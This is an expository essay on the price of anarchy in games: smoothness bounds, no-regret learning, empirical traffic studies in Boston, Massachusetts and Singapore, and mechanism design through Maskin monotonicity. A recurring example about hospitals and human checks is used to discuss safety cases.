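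Let z be the number of players on a road in s and y the number in s*. At most y players consider switching to the road, and each would have a cost of at most a(z + 1) + b there. The inequality bounds their combined cost by 5/3 of the road's total cost in s* plus 1/3 of its total cost in s. Summing over all roads shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, so every pure equilibrium costs at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2 times the optimum. Two teams first proved this bound independently in 2005, and both found games that reach it.

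One of those games, by George Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, has three players in a circle. Each player owns two roads, G and H, and the delay on a road equals the number of players using it. A player can take a short route on its own two roads, or a long route on the H roads of both other players and the G road of the next player round the circle.

If everyone takes the short route, each player's delay is 2 and the total is 6. If everyone takes the long route, each G road carries one player and each H road carries two, so each player's delay is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and the total is 15. If one player switched to the short route, there would be three players on its H road and two on its G road, counting itself, so its delay would still be 5. Nobody gains by switching, so the long routes form an equilibrium with a ratio of 15/6 = 5/2.

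Roughgarden also gives a bound that doesn't use a ratio. In affine congestion games, the total cost of any equilibrium is at most that of the best outcome on the same network with two copies of every player.

### Play that never settles

The bound also covers coarse correlated equilibria, which are probability distributions over strategy profiles s. In such an equilibrium, each player's expected cost is at most what it would be if the player committed to s*_i in advance. The smoothness inequality holds for every s that the distribution can produce, so it also holds in expectation. Summing the players' expected costs and applying it gives E[C(s)] ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·E[C(s)], which yields the same ratio, λ/(1−μ). The 5/2 bound therefore also holds for mixed and correlated equilibria, which are special cases.

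For repeated play, define a player's regret as the amount per round that it would have saved, on average, by always playing s*_i. The average total cost per round is then at most

λ/(1−μ) · C(s*) + (sum of the players' regrets)/(1−μ).

In affine congestion games, the bound on average total cost is 2.5 times the optimum plus 1.5 times the players' total regret. If twenty players each have a regret of 0.01, the extra term is 0.3, and it approaches zero as they learn. The bound holds even if the players use different learning methods and their behaviour cycles forever.

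The proof adds up the players' inequalities, so only their sum has to hold. The bound still holds when one player has regret, as long as the others together do better than their fixed alternatives by at least as much.

But the guarantee can fail for players who always switch to their best response to the current outcome, because they need not have low regret. Roughgarden cites smooth k-player games in which every coarse correlated equilibrium achieves at least half of the best total payoff, but such players visit only outcomes worth 1/k of the best total.

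### Players who are only roughly optimising

Suppose each player's cost is at most 1 + ε times what it could get by switching alone. Line 2 of the proof then gains a factor of 1 + ε, and the bound becomes

(1 + ε)λ / (1 − μ(1 + ε)),

provided μ(1 + ε) is below 1. For affine congestion games this simplifies to 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε). With ε = 0.1 it is about 2.89, and with ε = 0.5 it is 5. The formula gives nothing once ε reaches 2, although other choices of λ and μ still give bounds there.

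When drivers accept routes slightly slower than the fastest, total travel time can change by a much larger percentage. Cheng and Jiang join ten copies of Pigou's network end to end. In equilibrium everyone takes the narrow road at every stage, and the journey takes 10 hours. If each driver instead takes the wide road at exactly one stage, with a tenth of the drivers doing so at each stage, the narrow roads take 0.9 hours each. Every driver's journey then takes 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1 hours, while the fastest route, narrow all the way, takes 9 hours. By accepting a route about 1% slower than the fastest, the drivers cut total travel time by 9%.

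Tolerance can also raise the total cost. With negligible drivers and affine costs, Cheng and Jiang prove that the total can differ from that of an exact equilibrium by a fraction of about √ε in either direction, so a 1% tolerance can raise it by about 10%. The price of anarchy bound alone would allow a rise of about 35%. In networks made only of roads joined end to end or side by side, the rise is at most a fraction ε. An analyst who knows the exact equilibrium's cost can therefore get a much tighter guarantee than the price of anarchy bound gives.

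### Where the method is the best possible, and where it fails

Smoothness proofs use very little about equilibria, but for some classes of games they give the best possible bound on pure equilibria across the whole class. Roughgarden calls a class of games tight if the best bound from smoothness equals the true worst ratio for pure equilibria. He proves that congestion games are tight for any fixed set of nonnegative, nondecreasing cost functions.

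Parallel links are an exception. If costs are affine, pure equilibria there cost at most 4/3 times the optimum, but no smoothness argument can prove this bound, because it would also cover mixed equilibria, and some of those cost more. In the game with four players and six resources, the equilibrium in which players choose by rolling dice costs 3/2 times the optimum. Proofs of the 4/3 bound therefore use further facts about pure equilibria.

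Smoothness fails in network formation games for a different reason. Each player chooses which links to build, and in many models everyone's cost is infinite if the network is disconnected. Suppose one player switches to its links from the optimal network while the others keep their equilibrium links. The resulting network may be disconnected, so the left side of the smoothness inequality can be infinite, and no finite λ and μ work. The known bounds for pure equilibria in these games use switches that depend on the other players' equilibrium choices. Such switches can't be used for coarse correlated equilibria, where a player must commit to a switch before seeing what the others do.

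### Choosing the right switch

In games where players maximize payoffs, smoothness requires that the payoffs players would each get by switching strategies alone add up to at least λ·W(s*) − μ·W(s), where W is the total payoff, s is the current outcome and s* is the best outcome. Every equilibrium then achieves at least a fraction λ/(1 + μ) of the best total. This bound depends on which switch the analyst considers for each player.

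In the hospital illustration, the best total is 6, when both hospitals keep their human checks. If the proof considers each hospital switching to keeping its checks, the best parameters are λ = 1 and μ = 1.5, which guarantee only 40% of the best total, or 2.4. But a hospital that switches to dropping its checks gets at least 2 whatever the other does, so every coarse correlated equilibrium has a total of at least 4, or two thirds of the best.

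Auction theorists choose the switch similarly. Suppose several people bid for one item, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, and the person who values the item most values it at v. That person could switch to bidding v/2. Let p be the winning bid without this switch. If p is below v/2, the bidder who switches wins and gains v/2. Otherwise they may gain nothing, but v/2 − p is then zero or negative. Either way, the gain is at least v/2 − p. So in equilibrium this bidder's average gain is at least v/2 minus the average price, and adding the seller's revenue shows that the winner values the item, on average, at v/2 or more.

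In *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (2012), Syrgkanis and Tardos improve this half to 1 − 1/e, about 63%. They also prove that the guarantee still holds when many such auctions run at the same time, provided that winning one item doesn't make another more valuable to a bidder. If the auctions run one after another and bidders care only about the best item they win, the guarantee falls to about 32%. Combining guarantees this way is attractive for safety work because engineers could prove a property of each component and obtain one for the whole system, though the property here concerns value, not harm.

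*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) applies the method to algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same ranking algorithm. It shows that a game of this kind is (1, 1)-smooth under a condition that common models of noisy ranking satisfy. The total is therefore at least half of the best possible, including under no-regret play.

### Players who don't know one another's payoffs

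When players have private information, called types, a player often cannot switch to its part in the optimal outcome, because that outcome depends on the other players' types. *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (Roughgarden, 2014) solves this by having the player draw types for the others at random from the known distribution, then play its part in the outcome that would be optimal if those types were real. If types are independent, the drawn types have the same distribution as the real ones whatever the player's own type is, so the averages in the proof work out as before. The bound of 5/2 therefore also holds for affine routing games in which each player's origin and destination are private and independent of the other players'.

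The bound can fail when players' types are correlated. With n = 100, Roughgarden's n-player example has 110 roads, and each player's delay equals the number of players on its road. Ten roads are secretly chosen to be common, and each of the other 100 is assigned to a different player. Each player learns which 11 roads it may use, the 10 common ones and its own, but not which of them is its own. If everyone took their own road, the total delay would be 100.

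A player cannot tell the 11 roads apart, so picking one at random is an equilibrium. A common road then costs a player 10 on average (1 for itself plus 99/11 = 9 for the others), its own road costs 1, and the expected total is about 918. That is about 9 times the optimal total, and the ratio grows roughly as the square root of the number of players. Any player who knew the other players' lists could have avoided the crowd.

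The proof still holds when types are correlated, provided the switch depends only on the player's own type, as when a player switches to bidding half of their own value. More recent work covers more kinds of equilibria when types are independent. *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics* (Fujii, 2023) extends most of the known bounds to certain equilibria in which a mediator collects private information and sends recommendations, and gives a learning method that reaches them. *The power of mediators* (2025) proves a guarantee of one half for mediated equilibria in games where players' contributions to a shared total have diminishing returns.

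### Counting harm to people who aren't players

Line 1 of the proof assumes that the total cost is the sum of the players' costs, so in the hospital illustration the total leaves out the harm to patients.

Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, let the system cost C differ from the sum of the players' own costs J_i. Their generalised smoothness condition is

Σ J_i(s*_i, s_−i) − Σ J_i(s) + C(s) ≤ λ·C(s*) + μ·C(s).

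At an equilibrium, the first sum is at least as large as the second, so the left side is at least C(s), and the bound λ/(1−μ) follows. The ordinary condition gives no bound if the players' costs ever add up to less than the system cost, as they do when the players harm outsiders.

Suppose, in the hospital illustration, that each hospital's cost is 4 minus its payoff, and that patients suffer a harm of 16 if both hospitals drop their checks. The total cost is 1 + 1 = 2 if both hospitals keep their checks and 2 + 2 + 16 = 20 if both drop them. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the price of anarchy is at least 10. Generalised smoothness allows a bound that includes the harm to patients, but no proof can establish a bound below 10 while the bad equilibrium exists.

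Chandan and colleagues also show how a computer can find the exact worst ratio for a class of resource games with a given number of players. The computer solves for the worst game itself. It needs to consider only two outcomes, the bad equilibrium and the optimum, and can group resources by how many players use them in one, the other or both. It fixes the equilibrium's total cost at 1 and finds the lowest possible cost of the optimum, given that no player gains by switching away from the equilibrium. If that lowest cost is 0.4, the worst ratio is 1/0.4 = 2.5.

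This is a linear program because its objective and all its conditions are linear. Every linear program has a dual, and solving the dual here gives a set of weights that prove no game in the class has a price of anarchy worse than the bound. Anyone can check the weights by arithmetic without trusting the software that found them, so they are good evidence for a safety case.

*Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (2026) uses linear programs to handle bidders who cannot afford every switch in strategy. It proves a tight ratio of 2 for coarse correlated equilibria among software agents that bid for advertisers under budget and return-on-spending limits. The benchmark is a version of total value that accounts for budgets.

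### How much the worst case depends on ties

In the circle game, each player's cost is exactly 5 on either route. More generally, Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) prove in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* that in any congestion game that attains the worst ratio for its class, with or without tolls, every player is indifferent between its equilibrium action and its optimal one.

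They measure how firmly players prefer an equilibrium by its stability margin, S, which is the sum of what each player would lose by switching alone to their action in the optimal outcome, divided by the equilibrium's total cost. Without tolls, adding the margin to line 2 of the proof gives the bound λ/(1 − μ + S). For affine costs, a margin of 10% lowers the bound from 2.5 to about 2.17. Hill and colleagues also give a linear program that covers tolls and is sometimes tighter, but its size grows exponentially with the number of players.

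Fragility is a weak reason to dismiss bad equilibria, because a small change in costs can make one strict. If the H roads in the circle game cost 0.95 per user instead of 1, each player's long route costs 4.80 and switching would raise that to 4.85, so everyone strictly prefers to stay in the bad equilibrium. The short routes cost 1.95 each, so the ratio is still 2.46. Whether learning players would ever reach this equilibrium is a separate question, but an analyst who relies on fragility needs evidence of a margin well above 1%.

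### The ratio depends on how costs are measured

The 5/2 bound requires that the b in ax + b not be negative. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* points out that a curve fitted to real data can easily have a negative b even when every actual cost is positive. For example, a machine that takes one second per job plus one second to reset between jobs takes 2x − 1 seconds for x jobs. The paper proves that the price of anarchy has no upper limit when b can be negative.

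For example, suppose machines A and B each have a cost per user of x − 0.99, where x is the number of users on the machine. A lone user has a cost of 0.01, and two users sharing a machine have a cost of 1.01 each. Player 1 can use A, or B plus a detour that costs 0.99. Player 2 can use B, or A plus a detour with the same cost. If both avoid the detours, each has a cost of 0.01. If both take them, each has a cost of 1.00, and a player who switched alone would share a machine and have a cost of 1.01. Both players taking the detours is therefore an equilibrium, and its total cost is 100 times the optimum.

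Adding costs also assumes that one person's unit of cost is comparable with another's. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani object in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) that multiplying one player's payoffs by ten changes the price of anarchy but not that player's behaviour. They multiply the players' payoffs instead of adding them, and define a version of smoothness for products that also covers coarse correlated equilibria. An analyst who counts injuries or deaths already has a common unit, but must still decide how to weigh them against money and delay.

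### From expected cost to the chance of a disaster

A bound on expected cost limits how often very costly outcomes can occur. Suppose the ratio is at most 2.5 and the best outcome costs 10. Then the expected cost is at most 25 in every coarse correlated equilibrium. If a disaster costs at least 1,000, disasters can happen at most 2.5% of the time, because any more would push the average above 25. The general rule is Markov's inequality, under which a quantity that is never negative reaches K with probability at most its average divided by K.

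The analyst can tighten this bound slightly because no outcome has a cost below the optimum of 10. The excess over the optimum is therefore never negative, and it averages at most 15. In a disaster the excess is at least 990, so the probability of a disaster is at most 15/990, or about 1.5%.

For no-regret play, these figures limit the share of rounds with a disaster once regret is negligible. Over a year of daily decisions, 2.5% is about nine days, which would be unacceptable for most disasters. For the simple calculation to give 0.1%, a disaster would have to cost 25,000 while the ratio stayed at 2.5 and the optimum at 10.

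The analyst cannot just put the larger number into the cost function, because the smoothness proof must then hold for that function, and steeper cost functions give worse ratios. If the narrow road in Pigou's example takes x¹⁰ hours instead of x, the ratio rises from 1.33 to about 3.5. In congestion games with a limited number of players, the worst ratio grows exponentially with the power in the cost function. The ratio can be even worse when harm appears suddenly as a second user arrives, as in the two-machine example.

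The total also doesn't show how the cost is divided. An expected cost of 25 might fall evenly on a hundred people or entirely on one. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* shows that a total can satisfy the bound while every player does worse than it could have guaranteed itself. In the six-resource game, a lottery that puts three of the four players on one resource and the fourth on another has a total cost of 10, exactly 2.5 times the optimum. Each player's expected cost is 2.5, although choosing a resource by rolling a die would guarantee an expected cost of 1.5.

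That lottery is not an equilibrium, so an analyst can rule it out by using each player's equilibrium condition as well as the bound on total cost. These conditions limit each player's expected cost, but not the harm to people who aren't players. In the hospital example that includes harm to patients, the price of anarchy is 10, the optimum costs 2, and dropping both checks costs 20. Markov's inequality then gives an upper bound of 100% on the probability of disaster. This bound can't be tightened, because both hospitals dropping their checks is an equilibrium.

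## Do real systems settle, and do they come near the worst case?

A price of anarchy bound covers the worst game in a class, so a real system may do much better. Transport researchers have estimated the price of anarchy for several cities, and most of their estimates are well below the bounds. But the proofs assume that people have settled into an equilibrium, or at least learn with little regret, and simple learning rules can violate both assumptions.

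### Simulated drivers in three cities

Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, mapped the main roads of Boston, London and New York and computed how traffic would divide if every driver took the quickest route. They estimated each road's delay with a standard engineering formula, in which the extra delay grows with the tenth power of the traffic. For trips from Harvard Square to Boston Common, the equilibrium took up to 1.30 times as long as the best routing. This peak came at 10,000 vehicles an hour, which they consider realistic. The ratio peaked at 1.28 in New York, from Washington Market Park to the Queens Midtown Tunnel, and at 1.24 in London, from Borough to Farringdon. They left out traffic between other places, and they assumed an equilibrium without checking whether real drivers reach one.

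The 4/3 bound does not apply to delays this steep. If delays are polynomials of degree d with nonnegative coefficients and each driver is a negligible share of the traffic, the worst ratio is K/(K − d), where K = (d + 1)^(1 + 1/d). The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) gives ratios of about 1.63 for d = 2 and 1.90 for d = 3. The ratio is about 2.15 for d = 4, a common choice for road traffic, and about 3.5 for d = 10. Boston's simulated drivers were therefore far from the worst case.

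Youn and colleagues also found that closing any one of six road segments in Boston, out of 246, would shorten the average journey in equilibrium. This is an example of Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes the average journey longer when drivers choose their routes selfishly.

### Speed data from Massachusetts

Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, used speeds recorded every minute of 2012 on 13,000 road segments in Eastern Massachusetts. They converted the speeds into traffic flows, estimated how many people travelled between each pair of places, and found the delay curve that made the observed flows as close as possible to an equilibrium. With that curve and the estimated demand, they computed the routing with the lowest total travel time and compared that time with the total for the observed flows.

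During the evening peak in April 2012, the ratio averaged about 1.5 on each of three highway networks of different sizes. On the middle-sized network, which has 22 junctions, it was close to 1 on some days and above 2.2 on others.

This method cannot show whether drivers had settled, because it assumes they had in order to estimate the delays. The daily ratios also compare observed flows with the best routing of estimated demand. If the demand estimate is too low on some day, that routing carries fewer cars than the roads did and the ratio comes out too high, so the average of 1.5 is better evidence than the peaks. Zhang and colleagues caution that the figures are estimates, since each step relies on an approximation.

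### Recorded journeys in Singapore

Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *Routing Games in the Wild*, tested whether travellers had settled. Singapore school students carried sensors that logged their location every 13 seconds for up to four days, and the cleaned data covered the morning journeys of 15,875 students. Only about two thirds of students with several recorded trips kept to either public or private transport. Among students who used the same means of transport every day, 94% also took the same route, so roughly six in ten of those with several recorded trips kept both their transport and their route.

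People can stick to a bad route, so Monnot and colleagues also compared each student with the fastest one who lived nearby, left at about the same time, went to the same school and used the same mode of transport. Excluding the fastest students, the average gap was 6 minutes and the median 4 minutes 40 seconds, on journeys that averaged about 29 minutes. The students had something like a habit, but they were not in an exact equilibrium where everyone minimises travel time. Some may have preferred a cheaper or more comfortable route.

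Monnot and colleagues bounded the price of anarchy from above by dividing the recorded travel time by the time Google's route planner gave for the same journeys without congestion. No central planner could make the journeys faster than they would be without congestion, so the price of anarchy cannot exceed this ratio. The ratio was 1.34 overall, 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for cars. They called it the "stress of catastrophe" and renamed it the Free-flow Index in the journal version of *Routing Games in the Wild* (2022).

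The overall figure happens to be close to 4/3, but it mixes drivers with public transport users, whose journeys depend less on other people's routes. The figure for cars is the one to compare with routing bounds, though it includes congestion that no planner could remove. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, by the same researchers, had put the upper bound at 1.22 earlier in 2017. Part of the rise to 1.34 probably comes from a change in the baseline, which leaves waiting time out of the ideal public transport journeys.

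| Place | Where the traffic flows came from | Estimated ratio | Worst case for such delays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boston, New York, London (Youn and colleagues) | computed equilibrium for one trip per city | 1.30, 1.28, 1.24 at the peak | about 3.5 |
| Eastern Massachusetts (Zhang and colleagues) | inferred from measured speeds | about 1.5 on average, above 2.2 on some days | about 2.15 if delays grow with the fourth power |
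| Singapore (Monnot and colleagues) | recorded journeys | at most 1.34 overall and 1.86 by car | about 2.15 if delays grow with the fourth power |

None of these figures shows that people avoid bad equilibria. When each driver has a negligible effect on traffic, all equilibria of a road network have the same total cost, so "worst case" in the last column means the worst network, not the worst equilibrium on one network. A ratio of 1.3 in Boston therefore doesn't help predict which equilibrium the two hospitals would choose.

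### Why the ratio returns to 1 when traffic is very light or very heavy

The ratio also depends on the amount of traffic. Suppose Pigou's two roads keep the same delays but carry M units of traffic instead of one.

- If M is 0.5 or less, everyone takes the narrow road both in equilibrium and in the best routing, so the ratio is 1.
- If M is 1, the ratio is 4/3, as before.
- If M is 10, the equilibrium puts 1 unit on the narrow road and 9 on the wide one, for a total of 10 hours. The best routing puts 0.5 on the narrow road, for a total of 9.75 hours. The ratio is about 1.03.

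Equilibrium routing tends to be close to the best routing in both light and very heavy traffic, for a fairly general reason. Suppose a road with traffic x has a delay of a + bx^d, where a and b vary by road but d does not. The best routing minimises total travel time, which is the sum over all roads of ax + bx^(d+1). When each driver is a negligible share of the traffic, the equilibrium minimises the sum of ax + bx^(d+1)/(d + 1). In light traffic the first term dominates both sums, so both lead to nearly the same routing. In very heavy traffic the second term dominates, and the sums differ by almost exactly a constant factor, which doesn't affect which routing is best. The two sums can favour different routings when the terms are of similar size.

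Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017), in *When is selfish routing bad?*, prove that for all polynomial delays the ratio tends to 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic, whatever the network and however many origins and destinations it has. For other delays they require, roughly, that the delay curves grow at a steady rate, so that doubling already heavy traffic multiplies the delay by a nearly constant factor. Without such a condition the result can fail, as they show with a network of three parallel roads with smooth convex delays. Its ratio stays above 1 at every level of traffic, oscillating between two values.

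They also computed the ratio for the road network of Sioux Falls, a standard test case. It was exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour, rose in the middle range, and was about 1.005 at the median traffic of 360,000 trips an hour. This is consistent with the 4/3 bound for affine delays. For every volume of traffic, some affine network has a ratio of 4/3, but on any single affine network the ratio approaches 1 as traffic grows.

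The ratio can be 1 even when the outcome is terrible. Monnot and colleagues point out that a city in gridlock may have a ratio of 1, because even a central planner could not clear the roads. The ratio can also fall because the benchmark gets worse. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (Benita, Bilò and colleagues, 2020) models commuters who consider only routes whose length on empty roads is within a factor 1 + θ of the shortest. In Pigou's network, these commuters never consider the wide road, because the narrow road takes no time when empty. The equilibrium is then the only possible routing, so the ratio drops from 4/3 to 1, although everyone's journey still takes an hour. A safety proof therefore needs a limit on the harm as well as a bound on the ratio.

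### Learning that never settles

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2020), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, studied drivers who learn by multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule. Each driver picks a road at random, then multiplies each road's probability by e^(−η × its delay) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The learning rate η sets how strongly a driver reacts to one day's delays. As demand rises, play starts to alternate between two states, then the cycle doubles in length repeatedly until play becomes chaotic. The inefficiency can be large even in very simple networks.

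Suppose two identical roads each have a delay in hours equal to the traffic on them, and let η = 2.75. With one unit of traffic, the drivers converge to an even split and everyone travels for half an hour. With two units, an even split takes everyone an hour. It is the only equilibrium and the best routing, so the price of anarchy is 1. But if 90% of drivers take road 1 today, the delays are 1.8 and 0.2 hours, a gap of 1.6. Since 2.75 × 1.6 = 4.4, the odds on road 1 fall by a factor of e^4.4, or about 81, from 9 to 1 to about 1 to 9. Tomorrow about 90% take road 2, and the day after about 90% take road 1 again. Other uneven starting splits near this one converge to the same cycle.

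Averaged over time, each road carries half the traffic, as in the equilibrium, but the average journey takes 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.64 hours instead of 1. Total travel time on a road grows with the square of its traffic, so its crowded days add more travel time than its quiet days remove. Calculating travel time from the average traffic misses this. Similarly, the property "no road ever carries more than 80% of the drivers" holds in the equilibrium and in the time average but fails every day.

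These results do not contradict the no-regret guarantee, because the drivers have high regret. A driver who always took road 1 would travel for 1.8 hours one day and 0.2 the next, an average of 1 hour, while the learners average 1.64 hours. Their regret therefore stays at 0.64 hours a day, and their play is not close to any coarse correlated equilibrium. With that regret included, the smoothness bound on the average journey is 4/3 + 0.64/(3/4), or about 2.19 hours, which is above the actual 1.64.

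The regret is high because the learning rate is too large for the costs. Proofs that multiplicative weights has low regret assume that costs lie in a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, and that the learning rate is small relative to that range. Chotibut and colleagues leave the costs unscaled because they think it realistic that people react more strongly to longer delays. In the example, drivers who halved η when the traffic doubled would settle into the even split again.

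The Singapore data give some evidence against cycles of this kind, at least among students, because four days of tracking would have revealed a two-day cycle, though it might have missed a slower one. If the players are programs, an engineer can inspect their learning rates. A safety case that relies on no-regret play should record those rates and the range of costs they are based on.

### How long learners take to approach the bound

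Even players who learn cautiously need time. The usual guarantee for average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in Games*, show that the total cost approaches a slightly weaker bound much faster. Suppose that n players each have d choices, costs lie between 0 and 1, and everyone uses multiplicative weights with learning rate ε. The expected total cost per round is then, on average, at most

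λ/(1 − μ − ε) · C(s*) + n · ln d / (T · ε · (1 − μ − ε)).

The second term shrinks in proportion to 1/T. A smaller ε brings the first term closer to the usual bound of λ/(1 − μ) but makes the second term larger. The formula applies only when ε is below 1 − μ. In the two-road example, 1 − μ is 0.75, but the learning rate is 5.5 once the delays are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

For affine congestion games with ten choices per player and ε = 0.05, the ratio in the first term is about 2.7 instead of 2.5, and the second term is about 75/T per player. After a year of daily choices, the second term is still a fifth of the largest cost a player can have. Reducing it to a hundredth takes about 7,500 rounds, which is twenty years of daily commuting or about two hours for programs that choose once a second. These are upper limits, and learners may reach that level sooner.

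Foster and colleagues use a different algorithm to extend the result to players who see only the cost of the choice they made. They also extend it to populations in which some players leave and others replace them. In *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games*, Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) prove that the usual smoothness guarantee also holds for long-run average welfare in markets such as online advertising auctions, where each round draws new participants at random from large populations. Their proof requires that private information is independent across players and that each participant learns without regret.

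### Weighting equilibria by their starting points

If play does settle, an analyst could estimate how likely each equilibrium is instead of assuming the worst one. In 2016, Ioannis Panageas and Georgios Piliouras proposed weighting each equilibrium by the size of its region of attraction, the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. According to Monnot and colleagues' summary of the work, the resulting average is typically much closer to the optimum than the price of anarchy suggests.

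In the hospital illustration, let x and y be the probabilities that A and B keep their checks. Suppose both follow replicator dynamics, a model of gradual learning in which x changes at the rate x(1 − x)(3y − 2), so that A becomes more likely to keep its check whenever keeping currently has the higher payoff. B's rule is the same with x and y swapped. The curve x² + xy + y² = x + y separates the starting points that lead to "both keep" from those that lead to "both drop". If all starting points are equally likely, about 74% of them lead to "both drop". The average total payoff is then about 4.5, against 4 in the worst equilibrium and 6 in the best. The fragile mixed equilibrium has no weight in this average, because only starting points exactly on the curve lead to it.

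The 74% depends on two assumptions, the learning rule and the spread of starting points. If an analyst doesn't know where the hospitals will start, using this figure only replaces uncertainty about the equilibrium with uncertainty about the starting point.

A bad equilibrium with a small weight can also last a long time. If 1% of starting points led to "both drop", about ten of 1,000 independent pairs of hospitals would drop their checks and have no reason to restore them. If all 1,000 pairs instead took their initial expectations from the same announcement, they would start at the same point and could all end up in the bad equilibrium.

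## Can rules be designed so that every equilibrium is acceptable?

A price of anarchy proof takes the game as given, so it can't remove a bad equilibrium. Someone who writes the rules can try to choose a game that has no bad equilibria. If the right outcome is always the same, a regulator can order it. Rule-writers need theory when the right outcome depends on something the players know and the rule-writers don't.

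Suppose, varying the hospital illustration, that three hospitals use the same program and each knows whether it is sound or faulty. The regulator doesn't know, but wants the hospitals to keep their human checks if the program is faulty and drop them if it is sound. The hospitals are liable for errors, so they want the same thing. The regulator asks each hospital for a report and follows the majority. It is an equilibrium for all three to tell the truth, since none can gain by lying. But it is also an equilibrium for all three to call a faulty program sound, since no hospital can change the majority alone, and the faulty program then runs without human checks.

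Economists use the word "state", written θ, for the fact the designer doesn't know. A social choice function f gives the outcome the designer wants in each state. A mechanism fully implements f if it has an equilibrium in every state and every equilibrium in state θ gives f(θ). Majority reporting only partially implements the regulator's rule.

Making honesty a safe choice for each person doesn't rule out bad equilibria either. Suppose three people each name a number, the middle number wins, and everyone likes outcomes less the further they are from their own favourite. Naming your favourite is never worse than naming anything else. But if the favourites are 5, 6 and 7 and all three people name 0, nobody can change the result alone, so 0 is an equilibrium outcome. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, notes that such median rules can have untruthful equilibria with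 different outcomes.

### Monotonicity

Eric Maskin found a condition that every fully implementable rule must meet. Suppose outcome a is right in state θ, and that in moving to state θ′ nobody comes to prefer some other outcome to a that they didn't prefer before. Then a must also be right in θ′. Write u_i(a, θ) for person i's payoff from a in state θ. The function f is Maskin monotonic if, for all states θ and θ′ with f(θ) = a,

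[u_i(a, θ) ≥ u_i(x, θ) implies u_i(a, θ′) ≥ u_i(x, θ′), for every person i and outcome x] ⇒ f(θ′) = a.

The proof, which Maskin and Sjöström (2002) give in their survey *Implementation Theory*, takes a few lines:

1. Suppose a mechanism fully implements f. In state θ it has an equilibrium whose outcome is a.
2. Each person could reach certain other outcomes by changing their message alone. Since nobody gains by doing so, they like none of these outcomes better than a in state θ.
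3. If a has not fallen in anyone's ranking, they like none of them better in state θ′ either. The same messages are therefore an equilibrium in θ′.
4. Full implementation requires every equilibrium in θ′ to give f(θ′), so f(θ′) = a.

The rule for the three liable hospitals is monotonic, because dropping the checks falls below keeping them in the hospitals' rankings when the program is faulty. If the hospitals are not liable and prefer to drop the checks in either state, their preferences no longer depend on the state. Any mechanism then gives them the same game, with the same equilibria, whether the program is sound or faulty. No mechanism can therefore fully implement the regulator's rule, although majority reporting still has a truthful equilibrium and so partially implements it. This is a serious limit for safety work, where the harm often falls on people outside the game.

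Monotonicity is demanding in other settings too. Maskin and Sjöström report that if people may rank the outcomes in any strict order, and at least three outcomes are each right in some state, a monotonic social choice function must always pick the same person's favourite. But a safety case may not need a single outcome in each state. If several are acceptable, the designer needs only a mechanism that has at least one equilibrium and whose equilibria all lead to acceptable outcomes. Maskin and Sjöström call this weak implementation.

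### Solomon's dilemma

In the biblical story, two women, here called Ann and Beth, claim the same child, and King Solomon must decide who gets it. Both women know who the mother is, but Solomon doesn't. He can give the child to Ann (a), give it to Beth (b), or have it cut in two (c). The mother would rather lose the child than see it die, while the other woman would rather see it die than let her rival have it.

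| Who is the mother? | Ann's ranking, best first | Beth's ranking, best first | What Solomon wants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | a, b, c | b, c, a | a |
| Beth | a, c, b | b, a, c | b |

Ann ranks a first in both rows. Beth ranks a last when Ann is the mother and second when Beth is. So a falls in neither woman's ranking when the mother changes from Ann to Beth, and monotonicity requires Solomon to keep giving the child to Ann. He wants to give the child to Beth then, so his rule is not monotonic. Any equilibrium messages that give Ann the child when she is the mother are still an equilibrium when Beth is, because Ann has what she most wants and Beth has no new reason to change her message.

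### Maskin's mechanism and the integer game

Monotonicity is also nearly enough for full implementation. Maskin proved that if there are at least three people, and f is monotonic and satisfies a condition called no veto power, then some mechanism fully implements f in Nash equilibrium. No veto power means that f must choose any outcome that everyone, or everyone but one person, ranks first. In one version of his mechanism, each person announces a state, an outcome and a whole number, and three rules decide what happens:

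- If everyone announces the same state θ and the outcome f(θ), that outcome occurs.
- If all but one person do so, the dissenter gets the outcome they named, provided they would not prefer it to f(θ) in the state that the others announced. Otherwise f(θ) occurs.
- In all other cases, whoever named the highest number gets the outcome they named.

Suppose the three liable hospitals all call a faulty program sound. One of them can now dissent and ask to keep the checks. The second rule grants this request because the hospital would not want the checks if the program really were sound. The hospital gains by dissenting, so the false consensus is not an equilibrium. A hospital that dissents from a true consensus cannot get an outcome it likes better than the one it would get by agreeing.

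The same reasoning covers every false consensus under a monotonic f. If the outcome is wrong, it must have fallen below something else in somebody's ranking, and that person can dissent and get the other outcome. If people disagree in some other way, everyone except possibly one person can get their favourite by naming it with a high enough number. In equilibrium, all of those people must therefore already have their favourite, so the outcome is right by the no-veto-power condition.

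The method fails with two people, because when their reports conflict, the designer can't tell who is dissenting. Maskin's theorem therefore doesn't apply to the original two hospitals. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026), a paper on two-person bargaining, cites a proof that no Nash-implementable bargaining solution can be both efficient and symmetric between the parties.

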